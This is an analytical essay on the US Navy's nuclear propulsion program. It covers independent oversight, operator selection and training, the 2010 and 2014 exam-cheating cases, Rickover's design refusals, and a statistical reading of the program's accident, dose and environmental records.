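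Those who think self-regulation by a competent body is good enough can point to what NASA's team called the "independence dilemma": the more independent a reviewer is, the less he tends to know about the current state of the work. An auditor from Congress can count deficiency reports but may not recognize a bad weld. Well-informed outsiders are even rarer because most of the program's technical requirements are classified. The team also warned that each extra person with a veto reduces the authority of the manager in charge, and with it his accountability. Rickover objected to shared responsibility for the same reason.

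These are good reasons to keep experts close to the work and to be careful about granting vetoes, but they don't show that the experts should all come from one place. In 2003 the director interviewed every engineer hired for headquarters. All the new engineers took the same six-month course at Bettis, and the best were encouraged to stay for their whole careers. People trained this way are excellent at spotting departures from the standard, but they may miss a mistake in the standard itself because they all learned it as correct.

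The program brings in some outside knowledge. Its contractors receive the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's bulletins about faulty components in civilian power stations, and if a naval plant uses the same component, they correct the fault or replace the part. The bulletins help with pumps and circuit breakers that civilians also use, but not with a reactor core that exists nowhere else or a belief about crews that nobody outside the Navy can test.

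Naval Reactors' self-regulation seems well suited to catching poor workmanship and careless operation, but much less suited to catching an error that the director and his engineers share. More frequent outside reviews would reduce that weakness without giving anyone else a veto, provided the reviewers included reactor engineers and had the access that Congress's auditors had in 1991. They would need clearance to read the classified requirements, and they should have spent their careers outside the program.

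## How are operators selected and trained, and where has training failed?

Operators watch a reactor around the clock, while inspectors and auditors see it only occasionally. The first crews were experienced sailors, but the growing fleet needed more of them than were available, so in 1960 Rickover began taking top graduates who had never served at sea. By 1979 most enlisted operators came straight from high school and most of their officers straight from college.

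### Selection

Rickover didn't trust the Navy's ordinary personnel system to choose operators. Enlisted applicants needed a high school diploma, at least a C in a year of algebra, and good scores on math and science tests. A serious offense disqualified them, and frequent traffic violations could too, because Rickover saw them as a sign of unreliability.

Several of Rickover's senior staff interviewed each officer candidate in Washington, and then Rickover did so himself. Many senior naval officers wanted him to drop the interviews, set academic requirements and let the course weed out unsuitable candidates. He told Congress that college grades had lost their meaning, and that interviews could identify likely failures before the Navy paid to train them. His more basic reason was that some people could pass every exam and still be unfit to take charge of a reactor at sea.

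He gave no figures on how well the interviews predicted either problem. The candidates he rejected never took the course, so nobody could find out how many would have done well.

### A year of school and practice

Those who got in spent six months at the nuclear power school, then in Orlando, Florida, including about 700 hours in the classroom. They studied physics, chemistry, materials, heat transfer and reactor theory, which officers studied up to graduate level. They had weekly quizzes, a two-hour exam about every ten days and a four-hour exam at the end. The school banned multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so students had to write out explanations and calculations. Written answers made guessing harder and let the grader see where the reasoning went wrong.

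Two members of the academic division teaching the subject wrote and reviewed each exam, and a colleague took it as a trial. The division's director, the department head, a consultant from the Bettis laboratory and the school's commanding officer then all had to approve it. If a student kept failing, a board examined him orally and recommended probation or dismissal. The school couldn't dismiss anyone on its own authority. Rickover decided every officer's case, and a member of his staff decided the enlisted cases.

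Students spent the second half of the year, 26 weeks, at one of eight prototypes. They traced the pipes by hand through the hull and drew the systems from memory. They studied about sixty systems for around four hours each and collected some 1,000 signatures from instructors, some of which were embossed to prevent improper signing.

Trainees also operated the plant with an instructor beside them. At one site an officer had to stand at least 180 hours of these training watches, 70 percent of them at stations enlisted sailors normally ran, so he learned the jobs he would later supervise. To qualify, he had to pass an eight-hour written exam, a final watch in front of three judges, and an oral board. Any member of the board could fail him. Rickover valued oral exams because the examiners could probe every flaw in an answer.

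About 12 percent of officers and 20 percent of enlisted students failed academically during the year, even after screening and extra tutoring. The enlisted students had already learned a trade at ordinary Navy schools, so those who failed could go straight to conventionally powered ships. This presumably made it easier to keep the standard high.

Graduates then had to qualify again on their own ship. A new officer usually took three to six months to qualify as an engineering officer of the watch, who runs the propulsion plant during a shift. He then had to stand at least two four-hour watches a month to stay on the qualified list. Anyone who had not stood a particular watch for six months had to requalify for it completely. Everyone also had to requalify every two years, because Rickover thought knowledge faded even in people who stood watch constantly.

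Between exams, crews ran casualty drills, some announced and some not. Monitors corrected a mistake immediately if letting it pass would have reinforced a bad habit. Rickover warned that a poorly run drill could train a crew to operate the plant badly. The monitors compared notes right after each drill, and the ship's engineer went over the errors with the watch section when its shift ended.

### Following the procedure and questioning it

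Rickover required strict compliance with detailed written procedures, and he also wanted each operator to know "not only what he is doing, but why." These demands can work together, although they can seem to conflict because a sailor who has to follow a procedure may seem to have no need to think about it. An invented case illustrates how, using questions that Rickover said his instructors asked.

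A student has to start a standby cooling pump. Before he touches it, the instructor asks to see the procedure and has him explain the purpose of each step, what would happen if he skipped it, and what else in the plant the step would affect. The procedure is to open the inlet valve, leave the outlet valve shut, start the motor, check that the pressure rises, and then slowly open the outlet valve. The student explains that keeping the outlet shut reduces the load on the motor as it starts. The motor will still draw extra current, so he warns the electrical operator.

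An operator starts a pump's motor, but the pressure gauge stays at zero. If he had merely memorized the steps, he might open the outlet valve anyway, because that comes next. But he knows that a pump full of water should build pressure against a shut valve. Either the gauge is wrong or the pump isn't moving water, in which case it could soon overheat. He stops the pump and tells the officer of the watch, without trying to fix the problem himself.

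When a student follows the procedure, the officer can rule out a skipped step and look for a fault in a pump, a gauge or the procedure itself. If the procedure is wrong, headquarters can correct it for every ship. The student is allowed to doubt any step but can't rewrite it on the spot. In a fast emergency there may be no time to ask anyone, so it makes sense to drill the responses beforehand.

### Rickover's case against simulators

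Rickover refused to train beginners on reactor simulators, although companies had offered to build them and said they would make training faster. He told Congress that when a student makes a mistake on a simulator, the instructor moves a switch back and the lesson continues, so the student learns to expect no consequences. On a submerged submarine, the same mistake could shut down the reactor with an enemy nearby. Rickover went on the first sea trials of every nuclear ship, and more than half of a typical new crew had never been to sea. He said they could handle the ship only because they had trained under the conditions they would meet at sea.

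Rickover's own account makes the contrast between prototypes and simulators less sharp. Instructors at the prototypes also stopped students who were about to make a mistake, and monitors simulated some casualties by imitating the symptoms, because causing them on a real reactor was too dangerous. For rare and severe accidents, simulator training may work better, because the crew can let things go badly wrong and see what happens. Rickover's argument is strongest for a beginner's first months, when he needs to learn that the machine is real and that he can damage it.

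The program has since added simulators, but students still qualify on a real reactor. According to the Department of Energy, they now spend 24 weeks at the school in Charleston, South Carolina, and another 24 on a working plant. The simulators include large replicas of submarine engine rooms. More than 158,000 people have qualified as operators since the program began.

Training on real reactors can stop for years when the reactors need major work. The New York training site certified no students for seven and a half years, and resumed only after workers had refueled and overhauled one prototype and removed the fuel from another. During that gap, nearly all hands-on training presumably took place on the two converted submarines moored at Charleston. *Nuclear Power Training Unit Ballston Spa Conducts Change of Command* (Rabbipal, 2026) reports that the New York site had graduated three classes,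 with more than 200 new operators, by February 2026.

### Cheating on the *Memphis*

In November 2010 the Navy discovered a cheating ring on the attack submarine *Memphis*. Sailors had received answers by e-mail before their qualification exams, taken tests without a proctor and openly asked officers for the answer keys, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Navy exam-cheating may fall into 'grey area'*. The Day's *USS Memphis commanding officer relieved of duty* (2010) reported that the Navy removed the captain, Commander Charles Maher, on November 18, citing a loss of confidence in his ability to command. Investigators first looked at ten crew members, according to Military Periscope (2010), and the submarine eventually lost about a tenth of its crew to disciplinary measures.

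The Navy called this a rare lapse. One of the crew complained that cheating was common and compared the *Memphis* sailors' punishment to losing a license for life for driving slightly over the speed limit. The submarine force's inspector general investigated the claim of wider cheating and found it unsubstantiated. But two months before the *Memphis* case, Admiral Donald, then the director of Naval Reactors, had e-mailed the Chief of Naval Operations, "I wish I could tell you that we solved the problem," and admitted that there were still occasional cases.

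Donald was writing about a book by Christopher Brownfield, a former officer on the submarine *Hartford*. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Culture Problem Surfaces from the Deep* (2010), Brownfield recalled that he needed five attempts to pass a basic qualification exam, and that senior crew members had falsified his scores without his knowledge to avoid attention from headquarters. In an interview quoted in Old Salt Blog's *Cheating Scandal on Submarine USS Memphis*, he said that cheating was "almost universal" and that he knew nobody aboard who could have passed honestly on the first try. Brownfield is one witness, and the Navy didn't confirm his account, though he told the Christian Science Monitor that Navy investigators had never contacted him.

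### Cheating at Charleston

In the larger case, a chief electronics technician at the Charleston training site reported in early February 2014 that colleagues were sharing answers to a written exam. The colleagues were experienced enlisted instructors trying to qualify as engineering watch supervisors on one of the moored submarines. Investigators found no sign that students had cheated.

Someone took a master file of the exams and answers from a Navy computer before 2007. Sailors passed the "Pencil Files" around by personal e-mail, compact disk and thumb drive for at least seven years, according to *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* (Burns, 2014, Associated Press). The files held all 600 answers to five versions of the exam. The site used the versions in a predictable order, so a sailor needed only a tip, called a "Pencil Number," to know which set to memorize.

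The questions had barely changed since 2004, although the rules required frequent changes. In 1979, Rickover described similar safeguards for the prototypes, including limits on reusing questions and a yearly review. He also described a bank of approved questions with answer keys. Such a bank helps keep exams accurate and consistent, but one stolen file can compromise every exam drawn from it.

The first estimates were far too low. At a Pentagon briefing on February 4, Admiral Richardson, then the director, said the number of sailors implicated might be closer to 16 than to 160, but warned that it could change. Garamone (2014), in *Navy Probes Cheating Allegations at Nuke Reactor School*, put it at about 30 of the site's 150 watch-standers. After more than 950 interviews, investigators had implicated 78. Richardson cleared 32 of them. He removed 34 from the program, and the Navy began discharging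 them. Two others received suspended punishments. He considered the remaining ten the ringleaders, and they were still under criminal investigation that August. One officer received a verbal warning for poor oversight of the exams.

### Hard exams and the reasons to cheat

A few weeks before the Charleston report, the Air Force had found officers cheating on exams at a nuclear missile base in Montana. Reporters asked Richardson whether his sailors had also felt they needed near-perfect scores to win promotion, and he replied that his program didn't work that way (Department of Defense transcript, 2014). If he was right, removing the pressure for high scores is not enough to prevent cheating. The instructors still had to qualify, for roughly the third time in their careers, and many may have considered this exam a formality. When Richardson met the accused individually, they told him the job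 was stressful and they had seen little risk of getting caught.

Some former submarine officers blamed the exams. They said captains competing to show how proficient their crews were had made the tests too difficult and too remote from the skills sailors needed. The Navy has reason to resist this argument, because an operator who knows only what he needs on a normal day may not recognize an abnormal one. But an exam can be too hard to be informative. If nearly everyone on a ship would fail without cheating, a captain who tolerates cheating looks better than an honest one, who has to report a string of failures. Rickover had used exam grades to judge a ship's training, but according to Brownfield, grades on the *Hartford* were falsified for fear of attention from headquarters.

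*34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014) reports that the Charleston investigators recommended reducing the motive to cheat as well as protecting the exams. Richardson said he would ease the pressure on instructors and strengthen ethics training. Oral exams also help because follow-up questions are hard to steal.

Richardson relied on this point when he assured the public that the reactors were safe. The compromised exam covered one of 11 positions on a watch team. To qualify for that position, a sailor also had to pass an oral board and a practical test, and outside inspectors had seen no major problems with the watch-standers' performance. This is reassuring about the reactors, but it raises doubts about the exam's value. Either the sailors knew the material and the written test added little, or they didn't know it and neither the oral board, the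 practical test nor the inspections revealed the gap.

### Was exposure a failure or a success?

The program responded well once it learned of the problem. Richardson announced it within about a day and took responsibility, when he could have quietly dismissed a few sailors to protect the program's reputation. The training reactors were already shut down for maintenance, and he refused to let them restart until he was satisfied with the corrections.

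The program was much worse at detecting the cheating. The site had resident representatives from headquarters and regular outside inspections, and Navy inspectors had spent the previous four months reviewing the program's training and examinations, but none of them found a cheating ring that had lasted at least seven years. Seven of the sailors who knew about it told investigators they had kept quiet for fear of repercussions, so Bowman's 2003 assurance that nobody in the program feared reprisal did not hold for everyone at Charleston.

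The chief who spoke up had hesitated too, because he thought so many people were involved. Richardson at first credited the Navy's teaching about integrity for his decision to report. The investigators later found that news of the Air Force scandal had made the chief more worried about getting caught. He and the managers who acted on his report did well, but the program deserves little credit for the timing.

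No later case on this scale seems to have become public. That is mildly encouraging, but before February 2014 Charleston would also have appeared to have no such problem.

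## When has the program stopped work or refused a design?

Admiral Richardson gave up fairly little by refusing to restart the Charleston reactors, since they were already idle. Rickover was referring to more expensive cases when he told Congress about "facing the facts." He said the person in charge must resist wishful thinking, "brutally make needed changes" despite the cost and delay, and personally set the example. He said he had stopped work a number of times to redesign or rebuild equipment, but he didn't say when.

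### Suspect pipe on the *Nautilus*

In September 1954, about two weeks before the Navy commissioned the *Nautilus*, a 1.5-inch steam pipe burst during tests at the dock. The specifications called for seamless pipe. Electric Boat, the shipyard in Groton, Connecticut, had mixed it with weaker, welded-seam pipe in its warehouses, according to TIME's *ARMED FORCES*. The yard had installed both kinds in the *Nautilus* and in its second nuclear submarine, the *Seawolf*.

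Henry Nardone, a Navy project officer on the ship, explained the difficulty sixty years later in the U.S. Navy's *USS Nautilus Plankowner Shares Experience Working on Boat, with Rickover* (2014). Once a pipe was in place, nobody could tell whether it was seamless without destroying it. Workers therefore replaced every pipe in the engine room, presumably including some that were fine.

Admiral Manseau, the acting chief of the Navy's Bureau of Ships, announced on October 5 that the yard would have to replace much of the steam piping, delaying the ship by at least three months. The former submariner's blog theleansubmariner reprints the newspaper report in *whats that hissing sound* (2024). The Navy had hoped to start test operations in late October, and the ship sailed on January 17, so the actual delay was about twelve weeks. Manseau did not say how much the work would cost, but the whole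 ship cost $55 million.

The yard could easily have justified carrying on. *Nuclear Navy*, an official history by Hewlett and Duncan (1974), reports that the pipe was small and had nothing to do with the reactor, and that the yard was trying to finish by January 1. Neither Manseau nor Nardone said who ordered the replacement, so the episode is weak evidence of Rickover's personal resolve. But he reacted similarly in 1961, when a brazed pipe joint failed on the submarine *Thresher* and he required welded joints in all nuclear systems exposed to seawater, according to *What Sank The Thresher?* in *Invention & Technology*.

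### The sodium reactor in the *Seawolf*

The *Seawolf* was a harder case, because the problem was in the reactor's basic design. Its coolant, liquid sodium, carries heat very well but reacts violently with water, which the reactor had to heat to make steam. Engineers at Knolls used double-walled tubes with mercury between the walls, so that escaping mercury would reveal a leak before sodium and water could meet.

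The sodium-cooled prototype started up in New York in the spring of 1955, more than two years after the water-cooled one in Idaho. In July, mercury turned up in the sodium. By the end of the summer, the superheaters, which heat the steam further, were leaking too. Electric Boat had already launched the *Seawolf* and begun installing the same kind of plant, and the schedule left no time to substitute better parts before the first trials.

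The ship's plant ran well at low power in June and July 1956. During a full-power run on August 19, a sodium-potassium alloy that had replaced the mercury leaked and worsened corrosion. The steam piping cracked in two places and a superheater leaked.

Early in November Rickover told the Atomic Energy Commission that he was taking steps to replace the reactor with a water-cooled one like that of the *Nautilus*. Hewlett and Duncan write that the leaks mattered less to him than the limits of any sodium plant. Such plants were expensive and complicated, a minor fault could shut one down for a long time, and repairs were slow.

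Rickover kept the *Seawolf*'s sodium plant in use until the new one was ready. After makeshift repairs, the ship completed its first sea trials at reduced power in February 1957. Its crew went to sea with a type of reactor that the program had already given up on. Replacing the plant meant buying a second reactor for a new ship and giving up years of work at Knolls.

He could do this because he had paid for two designs from the start. Hewlett and Duncan point out that if the *Nautilus* plant had failed, the program would have had to solve the sodium plant's problems. The leaks would then have looked like one more difficulty to overcome, and everyone involved would have had a strong motive to believe the next repair would work.

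The program also delayed ships over single components. The submarine *Skipjack* went on its sea trials almost a year late, in March 1959, because a supplier couldn't make main coolant pumps that met the standards. Duncan reports that the pumps Westinghouse made instead worked perfectly.

### Who can call a halt below the director?

A factory inspector can stop work on a component by refusing to sign for a step, and the program's resident representative can halt an unsafe operation in a shipyard. Under Rickover, the representative could tell the yard what was wrong but not how to fix it. Prescribing the fix would have meant taking over the yard's job and its responsibility for the result.

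Rickover gave his representatives more direct power at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, where the Duquesne Light Company operated a civilian power station with a reactor he had developed. One of them was always on watch in the control room and could order a shutdown if conditions became unsafe. While on watch, he could do no other work, not even update a manual, and could leave only if an approved emergency procedure required it. The representatives were not allowed to use first names, joke, or socialize with the company's staff. Rickover gave them much of the credit for the station's record, though some of his engineers thought the station's design deserved more.

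On a submerged submarine, a mistaken shutdown is far more dangerous than it was at Shippingport. The engineering officer of the watch may have only seconds to decide, and the instructions on when to shut down are not public. Two early episodes show that there are intermediate options between full power and a scram (an emergency shutdown).

In 1953 the crew of the Idaho prototype plotted a route from Nova Scotia to Ireland on charts in the control room and ran the plant as if they were crossing the Atlantic. After sixty hours a condenser tube began to leak. Then a steam generator's control failed, its water level dropped and the reactor's power became erratic. The people in charge argued over whether to shut down, according to the Idaho National Laboratory's history, *Proving the Principle*. The crew cut power to half, restored the water level and kept going.

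The *Nautilus* had barely left the pier on its first trial when the engineering officer heard a loud noise in the starboard reduction gear, which connects the turbine to the propeller shaft. He switched to electric propulsion and then told the captain, Commander Eugene Wilkinson. Hewlett and Duncan write that Wilkinson would normally have gone back to the dock, but press boats were watching and Rickover didn't want to end the trial unless he had to. The ship continued down the river on its port propeller while one of Rickover's engineers and the engineering officer found a loose locking pin and replaced it within minutes.

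Both decisions turned out well. The prototype was a good place to find out how much trouble a plant could take, because it was on land and a failure couldn't drown the crew. On the *Nautilus*, Rickover kept going partly because of who was watching, which is close to the temptation he later warned Congress about. The risk was fairly low, since the ship had a second propeller and a tug was nearby. Submarines on patrol have no tug, but the program gave every one an independent means of propulsion for emergencies, so an officer can shut down the reactor without leaving the ship unable to move.

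### A hundred tons of shielding

Rickover also told Congress that he had refused to thin the radiation shielding, although people often pressed him to do so to make new submarines smaller and lighter. He replied that removing 100 tons of shielding from a typical submarine would make it only two percent lighter but would increase the crew's radiation exposure tenfold.

The first figure implies a ship of about 5,000 tons. If its builders used the saving to shrink the hull and kept the same engine, the ship would gain about a tenth of a knot, since the power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed.

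Rickover testified that operators of nuclear ships received an average of a tenth of a rem in 1978 (the rem is a unit of radiation dose). A tenfold increase would have brought that to one rem, still well below the federal limit of five rem a year for workers, so the change Rickover refused would probably have been legal for most of the crew. For a crew of a hundred, the extra dose would total 90 rem a year. By the risk estimates that regulators commonly use today, which are uncertain at such low doses, that would cause about one additional fatal cancer for every 25 years the submarine served.

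These numbers may also explain why Rickover didn't add shielding instead. Each added layer blocks roughly the same fraction of the remaining radiation. If 100 tons cuts the dose tenfold, adding another 100 tons would reduce it from 0.1 rem to 0.01 rem per person, a drop of 0.09, whereas removing 100 tons would raise it by 0.9. Rickover said he wanted exposure as low as he could "reasonably obtain," and stopping at the existing thickness seems sensible.

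Rickover chose this example himself, and it favored his argument. One two percent penalty is small, but ten would add up, and spare pumps and thicker pipes also add weight.

### Rules that make a defect harder to excuse

People usually argue for accepting a defect when it is found late and would be expensive to fix. Rickover's rules of conservative design help expose defects earlier or remove the excuses for accepting them. He gave Congress most of the following list in 1979 and added the last rule in 1982.

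| Rule | Effect on someone tempted to accept a defect |
|---|---|
| Design for the worst credible conditions, not average ones | Nobody can argue that a weak part is fine because the conditions that would break it are unlikely. |
| Provide spare components | A crew can switch off a doubtful pump and keep moving, so they have less reason to run it until it fails. |
| Make the plant ride out expected power swings by itself | Designers can't leave an unstable plant for a quick-witted operator to manage. |
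| Keep systems simple, with little automation | Operators can see a fault that an automatic control might hide. |
| Use materials with a record in the same kind of service | Engineers know what normal wear looks like, so they can't easily dismiss an odd result as a quirk of something new. |
| Build a prototype and full-size mock-ups, and test at length | Defects appear before a ship depends on the part. |
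| Prevent accidents first, and don't lean on emergency systems | Nobody can pass a bad pipe because the backup would cope if it broke. |
| Don't commit ships to untried systems | The program can cancel a failed idea without stranding a fleet. |

The mock-ups were wood and cardboard copies of the whole plant. Welders climbed into them in full working gear to check that they could reach each joint. Rickover would stand in one for a long time, picturing the movements a sailor would have to make to repair a valve.

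The rule about familiar materials works only alongside the rule about testing. Water was a familiar coolant, yet in early tests pump bearings seized and valves stuck after a short time. Atomic Insights' *Technical Hurdles* reports that hot, pressurized water had formed an unusually sticky film of corrosion on them.

Wide margins can also become an excuse for accepting defects. If a pipe is twice as thick as it needs to be, someone will eventually propose keeping one with a flaw in it. Rickover guarded against this by requiring a technical review and his permission for any departure from a standard.

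### Paper reactors and real ones

Rickover explained his distrust of attractive proposals in an editorial for a classified journal, dated June 5, 1953, while the *Nautilus* was under construction. *Admiral Rickover's 'Paper Reactor' memo* (Rickover, 1953) describes an "academic" reactor as simple, small, cheap, light, quick to build and suitable for almost any purpose. It needs very little development and is not being built. A "practical" reactor is large, heavy, complicated, expensive and behind schedule, and its builders are struggling with apparently trivial problems such as corrosion.

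In one example he gave, a typical paper design assumed uranium rods that would yield at least 10,000 megawatt-days of heat per ton, inside a simple casing, in water at 600°F. Nobody had got more than 4,000 from such a rod. Eight years of work had not produced a really satisfactory casing even at 200°F, and at 600°F bare uranium reacts violently with water.

The memo is useful to an official comparing a finished machine with a drawing, because the drawing's faults are still unknown. But it doesn't show that any particular drawing is bad. The *Nautilus* reactor was once a paper reactor too, and according to a note on the memo's republication, power-station fuel now yields more than 60,000 megawatt-days per ton in hot, pressurized water. Engineers needed decades to reach that yield, as Rickover would have expected, but it far exceeds the figure he had mocked.

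### What did the caution cost?

Critics in the Navy, the Pentagon and industry thought that someone less conservative than Rickover could build a lighter, cheaper reactor. In 1955 General Electric proposed studying reactors for surface ships with two shipbuilding firms, outside his control. The Bureau of Ships paid for the study over his objections, and in July 1957 the companies recommended a gas-cooled reactor for a large destroyer or frigate. Rickover's staff had already rejected gas cooling and easily refuted the claim that it would save much weight, but they did not get the project stopped until late 1958.

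Hewlett and Duncan think Rickover was probably right about the technology. They also think the Navy's leaders could fairly ask whether one group alone should decide what was feasible. Rickover's hostility to new proposals made it tempting to conclude that he was protecting a monopoly.

A National Academy of Sciences panel made a similar criticism in 1962. It acknowledged that Naval Reactors had often proved right when experts disagreed with it, but said that pioneers of a successful technology are "not usually the group best qualified to take the next major step forward."

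Later in the 1960s the dispute turned to whole submarines. Rickover wanted a fast attack submarine with a more powerful reactor, which meant a large and expensive ship. James Nunan, a Pentagon research official, argued in December 1967 that if the Navy waited two years it could probably have one that was smaller, quieter, faster and much cheaper. Rickover did not believe studies could produce all of that at once, the same argument he had made in his 1953 memo. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara rejected Rickover's ship. On January 5, 1968, days after Rickover learned of this, a Soviet submarine following the carrier *Enterprise* proved much faster than American intelligence had expected. The Navy eventually built the fast submarines as the *Los Angeles* class, but nobody built the one Nunan described, so its predicted advantages were never tested.

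The program replied mainly that it had examined rival designs. Its laboratories found that gas cooling saved no weight and that organic coolants broke down into tar under radiation. The program had also kept improving the water-cooled design. In the submarine *Narwhal*, commissioned in 1969, the natural rise of warm water could move coolant through the reactor without large pumps. Duncan adds that other navies and most civilian power programs chose pressurized water too.

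Those laboratories worked for Rickover, however, and Duncan's book is an authorized history. The popularity of pressurized water isn't fully independent evidence either, since Rickover's own station at Shippingport had influenced the civilian industry's choice. The Soviet Navy put a liquid-metal reactor into a small class of submarines, known in the West as the Alfa, that could exceed 40 knots. They were difficult to maintain, partly because the coolant would solidify if it cooled, and the Soviets built only seven. This supports the critics' claim that a smaller, faster ship was possible, but also Rickover's claim that one would be hard to maintain. The US Navy never made its own comparison at sea, because after the *Seawolf* it sent only pressurized-water reactors to sea.

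## What does the safety record show, and what can it not show?

Defenders of Rickover's caution usually cite the accident record. The Department of Energy gives the fullest account, with figures to the end of 2024. It reports more than 7,600 reactor-years without a reactor accident, over 177 million miles of safe travel, and no radioactive release that has harmed people or the environment. According to *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief* (Jones, 2025), the program had operated 273 reactors for over 7,700 reactor-years by August 2025. *Access anywhere, anytime* (Houston, 2026) put the mileage at more than 179 million in April 2026. The fleet's roughly 97 reactors add about that many reactor-years annually, so the total should be a little over 7,800 by December 2026.

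### What counts as an accident, and as a reactor-year

The Department doesn't define "reactor accident" where it makes the claim. The most natural reading is an event that damages the reactor core, because the program has had small leaks and evidently doesn't count them as accidents.

Naval Reactors publishes a threshold for radiation accidents. According to *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026), any event exposing a person to 10 rem or more would require a formal investigation board, and no event in the program's history has reached that level. But this threshold measures harm to people, not damage to reactors. The Three Mile Island accident melted much of a core without giving any worker that large a dose.

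The claim also leaves out the loss of two nuclear submarines with 228 people aboard, the *Thresher* in 1963 and the *Scorpion* in 1968. A reactor shutdown may have helped sink the *Thresher*, but a shutdown that protects the core isn't a reactor accident in this sense. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that surveys of both wrecks, most recently in 1998, found no sign that the fuel had released radioactivity, though the sediment contained low levels of cobalt-60 from the ships' cooling systems.

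A reactor-year seems to be a calendar year, whether or not the reactor is running. The Department of Energy (2021) reported just over 7,100 reactor-years in its 2020 edition, so the count grew by about 500 in four or five years. With 97 or 98 reactors, it could hardly have grown that fast if the program had excluded time in port. The mileage also suggests that the count includes this time, since it averages about 23,000 miles per reactor-year, which a ship averaging 15 knots would cover in roughly two months. A typical submarine sails farther than that, because the average includes carriers, which have two reactors each, and prototypes, which don't move. Still, much of the 7,600 reactor-years must have passed at a pier or in a shipyard, with the reactor at low power or shut down.

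### Radiation doses

In 2025, the average monitored sailor received 0.006 rem from the ships' reactors, and the average shipyard worker received 0.009 rem. By Rickover's figures, these averages were 0.1 and 0.25 rem in 1978. The combined dose of everyone in the program is now about 2 percent of its 1966 peak, although the Navy has more nuclear ships and about three times as many in overhaul. Since 1979, nobody in the program has received more than 2 rem in a year, less than half the federal limit.

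The dose record is in one respect better evidence than the accident record, because the program measures doses every year for more than 40,000 people, and a decline in standards would show up in the figures even if no accident occurred. Outsiders have also checked the measurements, though not recently. A federal health institute examined the Portsmouth shipyard in Maine in 1983 and judged its dose records complete and the chance of unreported incidents "extremely small." Congress's auditors reached a similar view of the program's laboratories in 1991.

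Low radiation doses show that the shielding works and that people repair radioactive equipment carefully. They are much weaker evidence about the chance of a core accident, because a faulty emergency pump would not raise anyone's dose until a crew needed it and it failed.

Studies of the workers' health have the same difficulty as the accident record, because the expected effect is so small that even a very large study would struggle to detect it. The Department of Energy cites four large studies by Yale, New York University and Johns Hopkins, the latest covering more than 370,000 shipyard workers, and says none linked radiation to cancer. Mueller and colleagues add that one study of a smaller group found a slight increase in leukemia with dose. By the standard estimate they use, one extra rem over a career raises a worker's risk of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.04 percent.

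The program's table of compensation claims shows a weakness of self-reported data. It lists 1,902 claims for radiation injury, of which 73 succeeded. But since 2023 the program has left out new claims by veterans, because it believes the Department of Veterans Affairs is granting them without medical justification. In 2025 alone, veterans filed 1,640 claims and won 128, more than all the successful claims in the table.

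The Navy has a good scientific argument for excluding these claims. Most of the veterans had lifetime doses under one rem, and by the standard estimate, radiation accounts for only about one in 500 cancer deaths among people exposed to one rem. The report also discloses the exclusion in a footnote. But the program decided which claims to count in its own safety statistics, and a reader who looked only at the table would miss most of the recent ones.

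### Harbors and leaks

Since 1971 the program's ships and bases have together released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity a year within 12 miles of any shore. That is less than the natural radioactivity in the seawater a submarine displaces. The figure excludes tritium and carbon-14, which the program considers much less hazardous. It also excludes up to 0.4 curie a year that ships release farther from shore.

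The main substance to look for is cobalt-60, which forms when tiny particles of worn metal pass through the reactor. In 2025 the Navy took about 1,300 sediment samples from American harbors, including Guam's, and found no cobalt-60. In earlier years it had found low levels near a few piers.

A clean result means more if the instruments could have found a problem, and monitoring in Japanese harbors suggests that they could. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's *U.S. Navy Report of Environmental Monitoring in Sasebo, Yokosuka, and Nakagusuku Wan* (2026) gives results for 220 sediment samples, also without detectable cobalt-60. But the samples from Yokosuka contained traces of cesium-137 that had drifted from the Fukushima power station after its 2011 accident. A method that can detect another reactor's fallout 14 years later would probably also detect a leak from damaged fuel on a ship at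 the pier.

Much smaller leaks can go undetected. In July 2008, workers servicing the submarine *Houston* in Hawaii found that a valve had been leaking slightly radioactive water. The Navy concluded that the leak had begun in 2006, and the ship had visited ports in Japan and Guam since then. The Navy's first estimate of the radioactivity released was under half a microcurie, less than a smoke detector contains. Four thousand such leaks would fit within the yearly figure of 0.002 curie, so this one doesn't contradict the program's environmental claim. It raises more concern about vigilance, because the fault went unnoticed for about two years in an organization that asks its crews to worry about picocuries.

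Earlier leaks were larger. In December 1971 about 500 gallons of radioactive water spilled into the Thames River in Connecticut while a crew was pumping it from the submarine *Dace* to a support ship. In April 1973 the *Guardfish* leaked reactor coolant while submerged in the Pacific, and the Navy sent four crew members to a hospital for observation.

The sites on land are in worse condition than the harbors. Houston told the Senate in 2026 that the program had about $7 billion in environmental liabilities. Much of this is the cost of removing old buildings, which any nuclear program would face. But the program must also clean up soil that its operations contaminated at Department of Energy sites, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. The claim of no adverse effect on the environment is therefore easier to accept for ships than for laboratories.

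Independent monitoring supports the program's harbor results, and several states still do it. The Environmental Protection Agency's latest harbor surveys date from 2005.

### How much can zero accidents prove?

Suppose every reactor-year carries the same small chance of an accident, *r*, and that an accident in one has no effect on the others. The chance of getting through one reactor-year without an accident is 1 − *r*, so the chance of getting through *T* of them is (1 − *r*)^*T*, which is very close to e^(−*rT*) when *r* is small.

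The highest accident rate that fits the record reasonably well is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. At that rate, *rT* is the natural logarithm of 20, or almost exactly 3. With *T* at 7,600, *r* is 3 divided by 7,600, or about one accident per 2,500 reactor-years. If the true rate were any higher, the program would have had less than a 5 percent chance of such a clean record. Statisticians call the shortcut of dividing 3 by *T* the "rule of three."

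The same formula gives the chance of a clean record at other rates:

| True accident rate | Accidents expected in 7,600 reactor-years | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 reactor-years | 7.6 | 0.05% |
| One per 2,500 | 3.0 | 5% |
| One per 5,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| One per 10,000 | 0.76 | 47% |
| One per 100,000 | 0.08 | 93% |
| One per 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

The record makes a rate of one per 1,000 very hard to believe. It hardly helps distinguish one per 100,000 from one per million, because we would expect a clean record at either rate.

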